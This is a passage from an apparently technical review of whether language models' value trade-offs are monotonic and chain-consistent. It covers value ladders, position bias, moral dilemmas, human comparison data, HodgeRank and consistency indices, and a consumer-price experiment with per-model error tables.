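For Opus with reasoning, between 38.1 and 58.0 per cent of curves rise and never fall. The upper limit is the share of curves with a trend. The lower limit is the smallest possible overlap between that 58.0 per cent and the 80.1 per cent of curves that never fall, since the two shares add up to 138.1 per cent. The same calculation gives 58.6 to 79.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning and 61.5 to 71.9 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning. Both models therefore produced a larger share of curves that rise and never fall than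 Opus did, regardless of how much the two groups overlap. Opus ranks first for curves that never fall because that measure also counts flat curves.

A prediction test in the same study supports this reading. The researchers used the ladder step and the identity of the fixed statement to predict held-out choices. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen answer in favour of the ladder outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen answer against it, so guessing scores 0.5. They then shuffled the step labels and repeated the test.

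For Opus with reasoning, the score was 0.961 with the true labels and 0.757 with shuffled ones, so the fixed statement alone predicted much of what Opus chose. For Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning, shuffling reduced the score from 0.891 to 0.526, which is close to chance, so its choices depended much more on which version of the outcome it was shown.

Across all configurations, the true step labels significantly improved predictions for 95.1 per cent of ladders. Even for Opus with reasoning, the figure was 85 per cent, so Opus responded to most ladders.

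### Why the base model came last

Only 10.1 per cent of GLM-4.5 Base's curves never fell. It was the only configuration the researchers scored from output probabilities, which rarely produce ties and so make the strict test harder to pass.

The check is harder to pass by chance with exact probabilities than with sampled answers. With exact probabilities that never tie, a model that ignores the ladder step passes about 0.02 per cent of the time. If it instead picks a letter at random for each order of the options at each step and repeats that letter in all ten answers, its shares can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Ties are then common, and it passes about 3 per cent of the time, roughly 150 times as often. The base model's 10.1 per cent is about 500 times the chance level for exact probabilities.

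The base model's dips also appear to be small. Its failing curves have an estimated average isotonic R² of 0.96, well above that of any other configuration. Sampled answers might have hidden many of these dips.

The GLM-4.5 results don't justify the conclusion that a base model contains many possible characters, from which later training selects, although *Incoherent Values?* treats them as strong support for that view. The gap between 10.1 per cent for the base model and 79.5 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which has had further training, combines the effects of training and scoring method. Scoring both versions from their output probabilities would separate these effects. Without the base model, the average strict score rises from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent.

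### Differences between subjects

Strict scores varied widely by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 38 per cent for personal freedom, 40 per cent for religion and 68 per cent for life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. Individual models varied even more. GPT-5.4 with reasoning, for example, scored 10 per cent on religion and 90 per cent on life and species.

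These extremes come from very few ladders. Religion has one, personal freedom three, and life and species four, while United States politics has 29. Each model's religion score is therefore based on 30 curves that share the same seven texts. GPT-5.4's religion score rose from 7 to 10 per cent with reasoning, a difference of one curve.

The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, since people disagree more about religion and personal freedom than about saving lives. They argue that noise alone would have spread the failures evenly across subjects. But noise produces more falls where a choice is close and the steps of the ladder make little difference, and both conditions can vary by subject. Testing the explanation would require many more ladders on contested subjects, compared with ladders on uncontested subjects whose steps affect the choice equally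 strongly.

### Model size and reasoning

The GPT-5.4 family doesn't fit Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have more coherent values. Without reasoning, the Nano, Mini and standard versions scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent on the strict test. With reasoning, they scored 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Mini, the middle version, scored highest both times. Flat curves don't explain its lead, because the standard version had even fewer curves with an upward trend. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two small open models, scored about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

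The researchers conjecture that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes values more coherent. They did not test this, and Nano's low score without reasoning is hard to square with the conjecture if Nano was also distilled.

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models tested with and without it. The only large gains were in the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano gained 32.9 percentage points, Mini 20.2 and the standard version 17.3. Opus gained 4.1 points and Nemotron 2.1, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 8.8.

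Some of the gain may also come from flatter curves. With reasoning on, the share of curves with an upward trend fell for all six models, by 3.3 to 15.3 points. Flatter curves can't account for all of Nano's improvement, because at most 25.3 per cent of its curves rose and never fell without reasoning, and at least 35.0 per cent did with it. For the other five models, the possible ranges with and without reasoning overlap, so the published figures don't show whether reasoning produced more usable curves.

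The researchers propose that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating coherence, because the gains were smallest on the subjects where models were least coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, gained 28 points on global politics but only 7 on personal freedom. Across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, however, the least coherent version gained the most.

Reasoning can also make position bias worse. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the estimated bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. Near a switch point, a bias of that size could determine most answers.

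### Why portfolio choices give a perfect score

All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested scored 1.000 on monotonicity. This looks like the opposite result, but their test directly compares two portfolios, one of which has both a higher return and a lower risk. That resembles the direct comparisons within a value ladder, where models also did well.

The choices in the monotonicity test were also easy. For seven open models, Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of preference as the logarithm of the odds of choosing one portfolio over the other. It averaged 6.1 when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, which corresponds to choosing that portfolio 99.8 per cent of the time. The average was 4.2 when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 1.8 when the two portfolios were of roughly equal value. In this last group, 42 per cent of the choices depended only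 on position, compared with none when one portfolio was clearly better. The monotonicity test leaves out these close choices, which is where switch points lie.

Their transitivity test does include trade-offs between return and risk. It scores only sets of three portfolios in which the first two choices form a chain. A model that chose at random would score 0.5, because the last comparison has only two possible outcomes. The scores were:

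| Model | Transitivity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 |

Buchanan and Foster say in their discussion that the lowest score was 0.957, but they overlook the 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku in their results. A score of 0.857 means that about one in seven of Haiku's chains ended in a preference cycle.

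Wording affected transitivity but not monotonicity. Presenting the portfolios in a compact format lowered Ministral 3 8B's transitivity score from 0.994 to 0.893, and a more neutral wording lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 0.986 to 0.890. All seven open models kept monotonicity scores of 1.000 under all three wordings. A perfect score on clear-cut choices therefore does not reliably predict how a model handles closer ones.

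Buchanan and Foster also give indirect evidence about the shape of the curves. They fitted a simple formula in which preference rises with return and falls with risk. It explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' preferences on pairs selected to make the effects of return and risk easy to separate, but only 48 to 71 per cent on randomly drawn pairs. Random pairs may differ less in return and risk, which would lower the figure, but local reversals could also account for some of the unexplained variation.

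In their continuity check, Buchanan and Foster describe the models' preferences as moving smoothly and monotonically, but they don't publish a count of falls. Such a count could be made from their data and would be the closest financial equivalent of the value-ladder test.

### Graded moral dilemmas

Exchange rates between lives depend on choices in which the number of people changes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, using six models that accept text and images. In each dilemma, acting would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of saved to sacrificed took seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1.

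Most models produced S-shaped curves when the dilemmas were in text. Llama 3.2 90B acted with a probability of about 0.1 at a ratio of 1:10 and 0.6 at 10:1, so its curve crossed 0.5, the switch point. When the dilemma was presented as an image, the same model's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio, so it had no switch point. LLaVA 1.6 34B had no switch point in either format because it almost never acted in response to text and almost always acted in response to images.

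Yang and colleagues report these curves as averages over nine dilemmas, each in eight variants. An average may never fall even when some of the individual curves do. Suppose a model's choice probabilities at four ratios are 0, 1, 0 and 1 in one dilemma and 0, 0, 1 and 1 in another. The model switches back and forth in the first dilemma, but the average is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The S-shaped curves therefore show that most models responded to the number of lives in text, but they do not show that the models switched only once in each dilemma.

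*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It varied how much would be lost by being honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's work, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars. Models that had to answer immediately favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time. The probability of an honest answer tended to fall as the loss grew, as monotonicity requires, but this is a general trend rather than a count of curves that never reversed.

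In other experiments, Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas without changing their meaning and changed the order of the options. These changes flipped dishonest answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. If this also holds within a series where honesty requires a growing sacrifice, a model would answer consistently while the sacrifice is small, and reversals would be most likely after it has switched to dishonesty. A researcher who stopped at the first switch would miss them.

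### Rates of switching in people

People also switch back and forth. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury gave participants a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10 to 100 per cent. In the first low-stakes round, 28 of 212 participants, or 13 per cent, went back to the safer lottery after choosing the riskier one. In the final low-stakes round, 14 participants, or 6.6 per cent, did so.

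Other groups have been much less consistent. Jacobson and Petrie (2009) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that more than half of a sample of Rwandan adults made at least one inconsistent choice between gambles.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 40.5 per cent of model curves that fell. Holt and Laury counted people who returned to an option they had abandoned, whereas many of the falls in the models' curves may not have crossed one half. The human rate is also based on one answer per row, while each point on a model's curve combines 20 answers.

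The format of the list probably helps people as well. Participants can see all ten rows in order, so they can easily notice that the riskier lottery keeps improving and choose a single place to switch. In *Incoherent Values?*, each comparison was a separate question, and the model could not see its answers to the other steps. A fairer comparison would give people the rows one at a time in random order and count switches across one half the same way for both groups.

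## Testing whether two exchange rates predict a third

Let r(AB) be the number of units of B that a chooser treats as equal to one unit of A. For three goods, chain consistency requires

r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC)

If one A equals 10 B and one B equals 5 C, then one A should equal 50 C. Suppose a direct comparison of A with C instead gives a rate of 20 C. The chain error is the predicted rate divided by the direct one:

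chain error = r(AB) × r(BC) / r(AC) = (10 × 5) / 20 = 2.5

A chain error of 1 means that the three rates agree. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln r(AC) = ln r(AB) + ln r(BC)

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91, while the logarithm of the direct rate is 3.00. The gap of 0.92 is the logarithm of 2.5. On this scale, predictions 2.5 times too high and 2.5 times too low produce gaps of the same size.

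Health economists have long applied the same rule to people. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many patients with one condition they would have to treat to match the benefit of treating one patient with another condition. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) call the rule multiplicative transitivity in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*. *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, a study of priorities between patients of different ages, uses the term cardinal transitivity. In both studies, the answers rarely satisfied the rule.

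### What a ranking test misses

The example above would pass a ranking test. One A is worth more than one B, one B more than one C, and one A more than one C, so there is no cycle. Single units would form a cycle only if the direct rate fell below one C, which would require a chain error above 50. The transitivity score that Buchanan and Foster computed for portfolio choices has the same limit, because it records only whether the third choice goes in the direction the other two imply. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) also distinguishes violations of order from violations of size.

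The example does contain a cycle, but it involves larger quantities than a comparison of single units tests. If each B is worth 5 C at any quantity, the cycle appears among one A, 9 B and 30 C. The chooser prefers one A to 9 B because it takes 10 B to match one A. It prefers 9 B to 30 C because 9 B are worth 45 C. But it also prefers 30 C to one A because 20 C are enough to match one A.

A trader could exploit this, because the chooser would swap 50 C for 10 B, 10 B for one A, and one A for 20 C, losing 30 C overall. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, recounts the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that a consumer with such preferences is "easily cheated". A language model's rates usually come from hypothetical choices, so a chain error does not show that the model would actually make these trades.

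### When a consistent chooser fails the product rule

The product rule assumes that the exchange rate between two goods is the same at every quantity. If the rate changes with quantity, a chooser with consistent values can violate the rule.

Suppose n units of a good are worth w × ln(1 + n), so each additional unit adds less value than the one before. Let w be 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
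|---|---|---|
| 1 A | 4 × ln 2 | 2.77 |
| 3 B | 2 × ln 4 | 2.77 |
| 15 C | 1 × ln 16 | 2.77 |
| 1 B | 2 × ln 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 C | 1 × ln 4 | 1.39 |

One A equals 3 B and one B equals 3 C, so the product rule predicts that one A equals 9 C, but it actually equals 15 C. The gap is much larger with weights of 9, 3 and 1. One A then equals 7 B and one B equals 7 C, so the rule predicts 49 C, but one A equals 511 C.

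The prediction fails because it takes the rate measured at one B, 3 C per B, and applies it to 3 B. Three B actually equal 15 C, or 5 C per B. Chaining at matched quantities fixes this. After finding that one A equals 3 B, the researcher measures how many C equal 3 B. The answer, 15 C, matches the direct comparison of A with C. This works for any value scale, because one A and 15 C each have the same value as 3 B and so must have the same value as each other.

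Chaining single units is safe if value is linear. If n units are worth w × n, then r(AB) is the ratio of the two weights at every quantity. It is also safe for power functions with a shared exponent. If n units are worth w × nᵖ, then

r(AB) = (w_A / w_B)^(1/p)

If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the same exponent, p = 0.5, one A equals 4 B, one B equals 4 C, and one A equals 16 C, as the rule predicts. The rule therefore holds when value diminishes at the same rate for every good, but it can fail when the rates differ. If C had an exponent of 1 while A and B kept 0.5, one A would equal 4 B and one B would equal 2 C, but one A would equal 4 C instead of the predicted 8.

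The same applies to the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which N units are worth a × ln(N) + b. If all goods share the same slope a, single-unit rates multiply correctly. If the slopes differ, then

r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC) × r(AB)^(a_B/a_C − 1)

For example, if one A equals 10 B and the slope for B is 20 per cent steeper than the slope for C, the direct rate from A to C is 1.58 times the product of the A-to-B and B-to-C rates. A single-unit test would report this as an inconsistency even though all three curves come from one scale.

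Linear value is a strong assumption for numbers of people. *When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) shows which conditions justify reading a ratio of patient numbers as a ratio of values. The conditions are anonymity, marginality and standard assumptions about choice. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which individual receives a given health improvement. Marginality means that only each person's own chances matter, not how outcomes are spread across people.

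Suppose one policy gives two groups of patients an even chance that both recover or neither does, while another guarantees that exactly one group recovers, with an even chance for each. Marginality requires indifference between the policies because every patient has the same chance of recovery under both. A planner who wants to avoid an outcome in which nobody recovers would prefer the second policy, which marginality rules out. Doctor and colleagues tested the conditions in an experiment and found only limited support for them.

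Exchange rates between nationalities need a weaker form of anonymity that applies only within each group, because a rate other than one means that the chooser treats the groups differently.

### The money version

When a chooser states differences in money, the consistency check adds the amounts instead of multiplying them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied this check to consumer choices. Six models judged flights, apartments and hotels for a user whom the prompt described in a sentence or two, for example as someone who mainly wants a low fare.

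The researchers asked the model for dollar amounts directly instead of inferring them from switch points. In one type of question, the model read two offers, each an item with a price, and gave the change in the second price that would make the user indifferent between them. A positive amount means the second offer is better, so its price could rise.

Ford and colleagues assume that the value of an offer is the dollar value of the item minus its price. If d(a, b) is the stated amount for offers a and b, then

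d(a, b) = U(b) − U(a)

and, for a third offer c,

d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c)

because U(b) cancels out. Suppose flight b could cost 40 dollars more before it was only as good as flight a, and flight c could cost 25 dollars more before it was only as good as flight b. Then c could cost 65 dollars more before it was only as good as a. If the model's direct answer is 30 dollars, the chain error is 35 dollars.

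This version doesn't need matched quantities as long as a dollar is worth the same in every comparison. A dollar's value can vary even for a consistent user, if they have a fixed budget or if each dollar matters more to them as spending rises. Ford and colleagues note that their model excludes such cases.

Ford and colleagues also measure the same difference in another way, by asking for the most the user would pay for each item when no price is listed. Suppose the answers are 400 dollars for one flight and 450 for another, and the listed prices are 300 and 320. The user gains 100 dollars from the first offer and 130 from the second, so a direct comparison should favor the second offer by 30 dollars. This tests whether the answers to two types of question agree, while the path test uses only one type. They found frequent violations of both.

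### Loops among many goods

With more than three goods, it is easier to work with logarithmic rates. Let X(ij) = ln r(ij), so that X(ji) = −X(ij). Going from A to B to C and back to A gives the loop sum

X(AB) + X(BC) + X(CA)

This sum is zero if the three rates are consistent and 0.92 in the example with a chain error of 2.5.

If rates do not depend on quantity, a single value scale that reproduces all of them exists if and only if the log rates around every loop sum to zero. If every good has a logarithmic value s and X(ij) = s(i) − s(j), each value in a loop is added once and subtracted once, so the loop sums to zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set one good's value to zero and find every other good's value by adding the log rates along any path from that good to the first, because every path gives the same result. Ford and colleagues use this argument for dollar differences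 between offers.

Currency markets very nearly satisfy this condition. Jiang and colleagues reproduce rates from 6 November 2007 in which one US dollar equals 0.6869 euros and one euro equals 166.9365 yen. Multiplying these gives 114.67 yen per dollar, which matches the direct rate. If the two differed by much, traders could profit from the gap, and their trades would close it. No similar process corrects the exchange rates implied by a model's choices.

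The number of possible checks depends on how many pairs the researcher measures. Putting N goods on one scale requires N − 1 rates that connect them all, and each additional rate provides one independent check. Three goods have three rates and therefore one check. The seven currencies in the example have 21 rates and 15 checks. A study that only compares each good with a single reference good has no checks.

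Testing whether exchange ratios fit a single value scale requires at least three goods. Hosoya shows that with two goods, any pattern of exchange ratios fits some value scale, even if the ratios change with the quantities. Fitting a single scale is a very restrictive condition when there are three or more goods.

If the researcher has measured every pair, checking all the triangles is enough, because any longer loop can be split into triangles. If some pairs are missing, this check can miss inconsistencies in longer loops. Suppose one A equals 10 B, one B equals 5 C, one C equals 2 D, and one A equals 25 D, but nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The first three rates predict that one A equals 100 D, four times the measured rate, so the four-good loop has a chain error of 4. A triangle test would miss this error because no three goods form a complete triangle. Jiang and colleagues also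 give an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six items is not.

### Separating the best scale from the inconsistency

Measured rates will rarely satisfy every loop exactly. The method of Jiang and colleagues, known as HodgeRank, finds the value scale that comes closest. It chooses the values s that minimise

Σ w(ij) × (s(i) − s(j) − X(ij))²

where the weight w(ij) can reflect the number of comparisons behind each rate. The part of the data that this scale cannot reproduce is the leftover inconsistency. HodgeRank then divides the leftover into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency that appears only in longer loops.

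In the three-good example with equal weights, the method spreads the logarithmic gap of 0.92 equally across the three rates:

| Rate | Measured | On the best scale |
|---|---|---|
| Units of B equal to one A | 10 | 7.4 |
| Units of C equal to one B | 5 | 3.7 |
| Units of C equal to one A | 20 | 27.1 |

The best scale is a compromise between the three measured rates and reproduces none of them. The method doesn't show which rate was wrong.

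Jiang and colleagues summarise the leftover with a cyclicity ratio, which is the squared size of the leftover divided by that of the data. This ratio can be misleading for exchange rates because it also depends on how far apart the goods are in value. It is only 1.7 per cent in the example, but it would be 24 per cent if one A equalled 2 B, one B equalled 2 C and one A equalled 1.6 C, even though the chain error would still be 2.5.

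Thomas Saaty developed another measure, the consistency index, which decision analysts use for tables of pairwise ratios. *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2013) states that a table is consistent when the product rule holds for every set of three items. Saaty's index measures how far a table departs from this condition. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) explains that dividing the index by its average for random tables gives a consistency ratio.

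For three goods, the index depends only on the chain error. A chain error of 2.5 gives an index of 0.047 and a consistency ratio of 0.08 to 0.09, depending on which published average for random tables is used. Under a common rule of thumb, ratios up to 0.1 are acceptable, so these rates would pass even though the direct and predicted values differ by a factor of 2.5.

HodgeRank can also locate the inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues applied it to viewers' ratings of six films on Netflix. For each triangle, they divided the loop sum equally among its three pairs and compared the result with each pair's distance on the best scale. The inconsistency exceeded the distance for only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, in two triangles, where it was 3.6 and 4.1 times as large. Their order also depended on the method used to combine the ratings. For exchange rates, the same calculation would identify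 pairs whose rate depends heavily on the goods in between.

Ford and colleagues use a similar least-squares fit for dollar amounts. They give every item its own value and calculate the root mean square of the remaining errors. Noise alone makes this figure greater than zero. In the flight experiment, each user description had 38 questions with 15 answers each, and the fit estimated 19 item values. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 dollars, a perfectly consistent model would still have an error of about 3.65 dollars. The researchers therefore simulated consistent models with the observed amount of noise and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

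### Why rates from one fitted scale always chain

Rates calculated from one fitted value scale, like those of Mazeika and colleagues, cannot fail the chain test at matched quantities.

Suppose that, on the fitted curves, one A has the same value as n B:

U_A(1) = U_B(n)

and that n B have the same value as m C:

U_B(n) = U_C(m)

Then U_A(1) = U_C(m), which is the equation for the direct rate between A and C. The chain error is therefore exactly 1 whatever the model answered, and even a scale fitted to random answers would pass. In the HodgeRank example, the best-scale rates of 7.4, 3.7 and 27.1 multiply correctly, so a reader who saw only those rates could not tell that the measured rates had a chain error of 2.5.

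*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a linear model that describes an agent by three weights that sum to one, including a weight for material payoffs and a weight for environmental benefits. An environmental rate of 2 means that the agent is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one environmental unit. Two rates determine all three weights, and therefore the third rate. For example, if the weights are 0.25 for material payoffs, 0.5 for the environment and 0.25 for the third good, one environmental unit is worth two tokens and one unit of the third good is worth one token. Given those two rates, the model always values one environmental unit at two units of the third good, whatever data it is fitted to.

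Reporting rates relative to a single reference can also hide inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues express the value of lives in different countries relative to lives in one country, such as Japan. Dividing two of these rates gives a rate between two other countries that will satisfy the product rule, even if the rate implied by the model's direct choices between those countries would not.

Mazeika and colleagues also combine comparisons in both directions, which makes their rates reciprocal, so r(BA) = 1/r(AB). Single-unit rates need not be reciprocal. In the earlier example with values of w × ln(1 + n), one A equals 3 B, but one B equals 0.41 A instead of one third of an A. A reciprocal rate therefore does not show that the exchange rate depends on the quantity.

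### Measuring the three rates directly

A real test of chain consistency needs three separate series of rising stakes:

1. Compare one A with increasing numbers of B. Suppose the switch point is 13 B.
2. Compare 13 B with increasing numbers of C. The switch point is the predicted rate between A and C.
3. Compare one A with increasing numbers of C. The switch point is the direct rate.

Each pair's switch point should come only from answers about that pair. Ford and colleagues put every question in a separate prompt without the earlier questions or answers, so a model can't match its answer to earlier ones.

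A switch point may not be a whole number, which is a problem for goods that can't be divided, such as lives. If one A equals 1.4 B, using one B in the next comparison is almost 30 per cent too few. Starting with 100 A reduces this error because the researcher can then use about 140 B.

The chain error also includes the noise from all three measurements. For the invented shares in the first section, with twenty answers at each stake, a fitted logistic curve gives the logarithm of the switch point a standard error of about 0.14. If the three rates are independent and equally precise, the logarithm of the chain error has a standard error √3 times as large, or about 0.25. A perfectly consistent model could then easily show a chain error of up to a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, but a factor of 2.5 would be strong evidence of inconsistency. If the twenty answers contained only as much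 information as two, the limit would rise to about 4.6, and a chain error of 2.5 could be noise.

Position bias can turn each switch point into a range. Suppose one A equals 8 to 12 B and one B equals 4 to 6 C, at any quantity. Multiplying these ranges predicts that one A equals 32 to 72 C. A direct range of 25 to 40 C would overlap with this prediction, so it would not be clear evidence of a violation of transitivity.

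If a model switches back and forth between options, the prediction is ambiguous. In the first section's example, the model switched at about 13, 40 and 58 people from group B. If one B equals 2 C, these switch points predict rates of about 26, 80 and 116 C, and one of them could match the direct rate by luck. Researchers should therefore check monotonicity before they test transitivity.

Respondents who always favour the same group, however small it is, have no switch point and so no trade-off ratio. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, their plan for an Australian survey on health gains for children and adults, which includes a chaining test. A short series of questions can't distinguish these respondents from those with a very strong preference. Some earlier studies assigned them a small willingness to trade,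 while others excluded them.

If a respondent never switches within a series, assigning an exact rate could create or hide an error in a chain test that has nothing to do with the respondent's choices, so it is safer to record only a limit on the rate. Suppose a model chooses one A over 100 B, the highest stake in the series, and values 100 B the same as 500 C. To be consistent, it should choose one A over 500 C. If its switch point in the direct comparison of A and C is 200 C, its choices are inconsistent, even though the exact rate between A and B is unknown.

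## How far chained rates miss in models and in people

The best evidence on whether language models' trade-offs chain comes from consumer choices. In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked six models how a described user would value flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For five of them, the direct comparison of two offers often differed from the sum of the answers linking them through a third offer. People's answers about health trade-offs also fail to chain, and their average errors are mostly in the same direction.

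### The consumer-price experiment

Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. For 240 questions, it gave the price change that would make two offers equally good for the user. For the other 60, it gave the most the user would pay for a single item with no listed price. The researchers wrote three user descriptions for each type of product, such as an apartment hunter who mainly wants low rent and another who mainly wants space.

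The flights differed in travel time and airline, and the apartments in size, commute, number of bedrooms and building type. The three hotel rooms differed only in their rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5.0 stars), and each appeared at 100, 550 and 1,000 dollars a night.

The main tests used 48 pairs of offers, counting each user description separately. For every pair, Ford and colleagues compared the model's direct answer with the sums along two different two-step paths, giving 96 path tests, and with the difference between the model's separate valuations of the two items, giving another 48.

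The paper doesn't report answers to individual questions, so this example uses hotel offers from the experiment with invented answers. The model compares a 2.8-star room at 550 dollars with a 5.0-star room at 1,000 dollars. The path goes through the 5.0-star room at 550 dollars.

| Method | The model's answers | Price cut the 5.0-star room needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The 5.0-star room must become 200 dollars cheaper | 200 dollars |
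| Path | At 550 dollars each, the 5.0-star room is 120 dollars better; raising its price to 1,000 dollars makes it 450 dollars worse | 450 − 120 = 330 dollars |
| Separate valuations | The user would pay at most 180 dollars for the 2.8-star room and 320 dollars for the 5.0-star room | (1,000 − 320) − (550 − 180) = 310 dollars |

The path test shows a gap of 130 dollars and the separate-valuation test a gap of 110 dollars. Both tests use the direct answer, so one odd direct answer can make both fail.

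A comparison fails if the 95 per cent confidence interval around the gap excludes zero. The interval is wider when the model's answers vary more from run to run. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the interval around the gap of 110 dollars runs from 22 to 198 dollars, and the comparison fails. If the standard deviation is 150 dollars, the interval runs from −21 to 241 dollars, and the comparison passes.

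### Failures and reversed preferences

The table shows how often each model failed the two tests and how often the two methods favoured opposite offers. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only if both estimates were clearly different from zero.

| Model | Path test failed (%) | Path test reversed (%) | Separate-valuation test failed (%) | Separate-valuation test reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
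| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 4.2 | 85.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2 | 2.1 | 87.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1 | 1.0 | 77.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 2.1 |

A perfectly consistent model would fail about 5 per cent of these comparisons by chance. Qwen's failure rate on the path test is close to that, and all the other failure rates are far above it. Across all six models, 44 per cent of the path tests and 73 per cent of the separate-valuation tests failed. Reversals were much rarer, at 1.2 and 6.6 per cent respectively.

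The path test is easier to pass partly because it uses the same type of question throughout, which lets some errors cancel out. A model that understated every difference between two offers by a third would still give answers that add up along any path, but those answers wouldn't match its separate valuations. Similarly, if a model shrank the logarithm of every exchange rate by a third, the rates would still multiply correctly. Passing a chain test therefore doesn't show that the rates are the right size.

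In the separate-valuation test, hotel comparisons had large errors more often than flight comparisons but were reversed less often. The gap was clearly at least a quarter of the average price in 37 of 72 hotel comparisons, but only one of the 72 was a reversal. For flights, only 6 of 108 gaps were that large, yet 12 comparisons were reversals. This is probably because hotel prices, when they differed, were at least 450 dollars apart, so the better offer was often clear. The flight offers were probably closer in value, so a smaller error could change which one came out ahead. The amounts can therefore be far off even when reversals are rare.

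### The error left by the best single scale

Ford and colleagues ran their least-squares fit separately for each user and product type, which gave nine fits per model. After a correction for multiple tests, five models were inconsistent in all nine fits, and Qwen was inconsistent in four. The next table shows the typical error remaining after the fit, as a percentage of the average listed price.

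| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but did not have the smallest errors. For apartments, its average error was 65 dollars a month, compared with 38 dollars for Claude Opus 4.8, yet Opus was inconsistent for all three apartment hunters and Qwen for none. Noise in Qwen's answers probably explains this. Its error for the rent-focused user was 67 dollars, which is what a consistent model would produce if its individual answers had a standard deviation of about 380 dollars. Failure rates alone can therefore make a noisy model look more consistent than a less noisy one.

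The hotel errors are several times larger than the others, partly because of the design. The flight fit had 19 adjustable values for 38 questions, and the apartment fit had 21 for 39, so each could absorb about half of the inconsistency. The hotel fit had only 3 for 23 questions. A standard correction for the number of fitted values raises the flight errors by 41 per cent, the apartment errors by 47 per cent and the hotel errors by 7 per cent. After this correction, the hotel errors are still at least 20 per cent of the price, compared with at most 9 per cent for the other products.

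Listed prices may explain some of the rest. Each hotel room appeared at three prices and each apartment at only one, so the hotel questions were a much harder test of whether a model values an item the same when its listed price changes. A model that rates a room more highly because it costs 1,000 dollars would do badly on them.

The errors also varied with the user description. The flight error was smallest for the user who mainly wanted a low fare in four of the six models, and the hotel error was smallest for the user who mainly wanted a low nightly price in five of the six. When a model assigns little dollar value to comfort or speed, the amounts it can get wrong are smaller, so a small dollar error may reflect the user's priorities more than the model's consistency.

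### Longer paths

In a separate experiment, Ford and colleagues cut a single change, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal-looking steps. They compared the sum of the steps with the direct answer on four paths, two about flights and two about apartments. These are the average errors as a percentage of the average price:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
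|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.3 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 36.2 |
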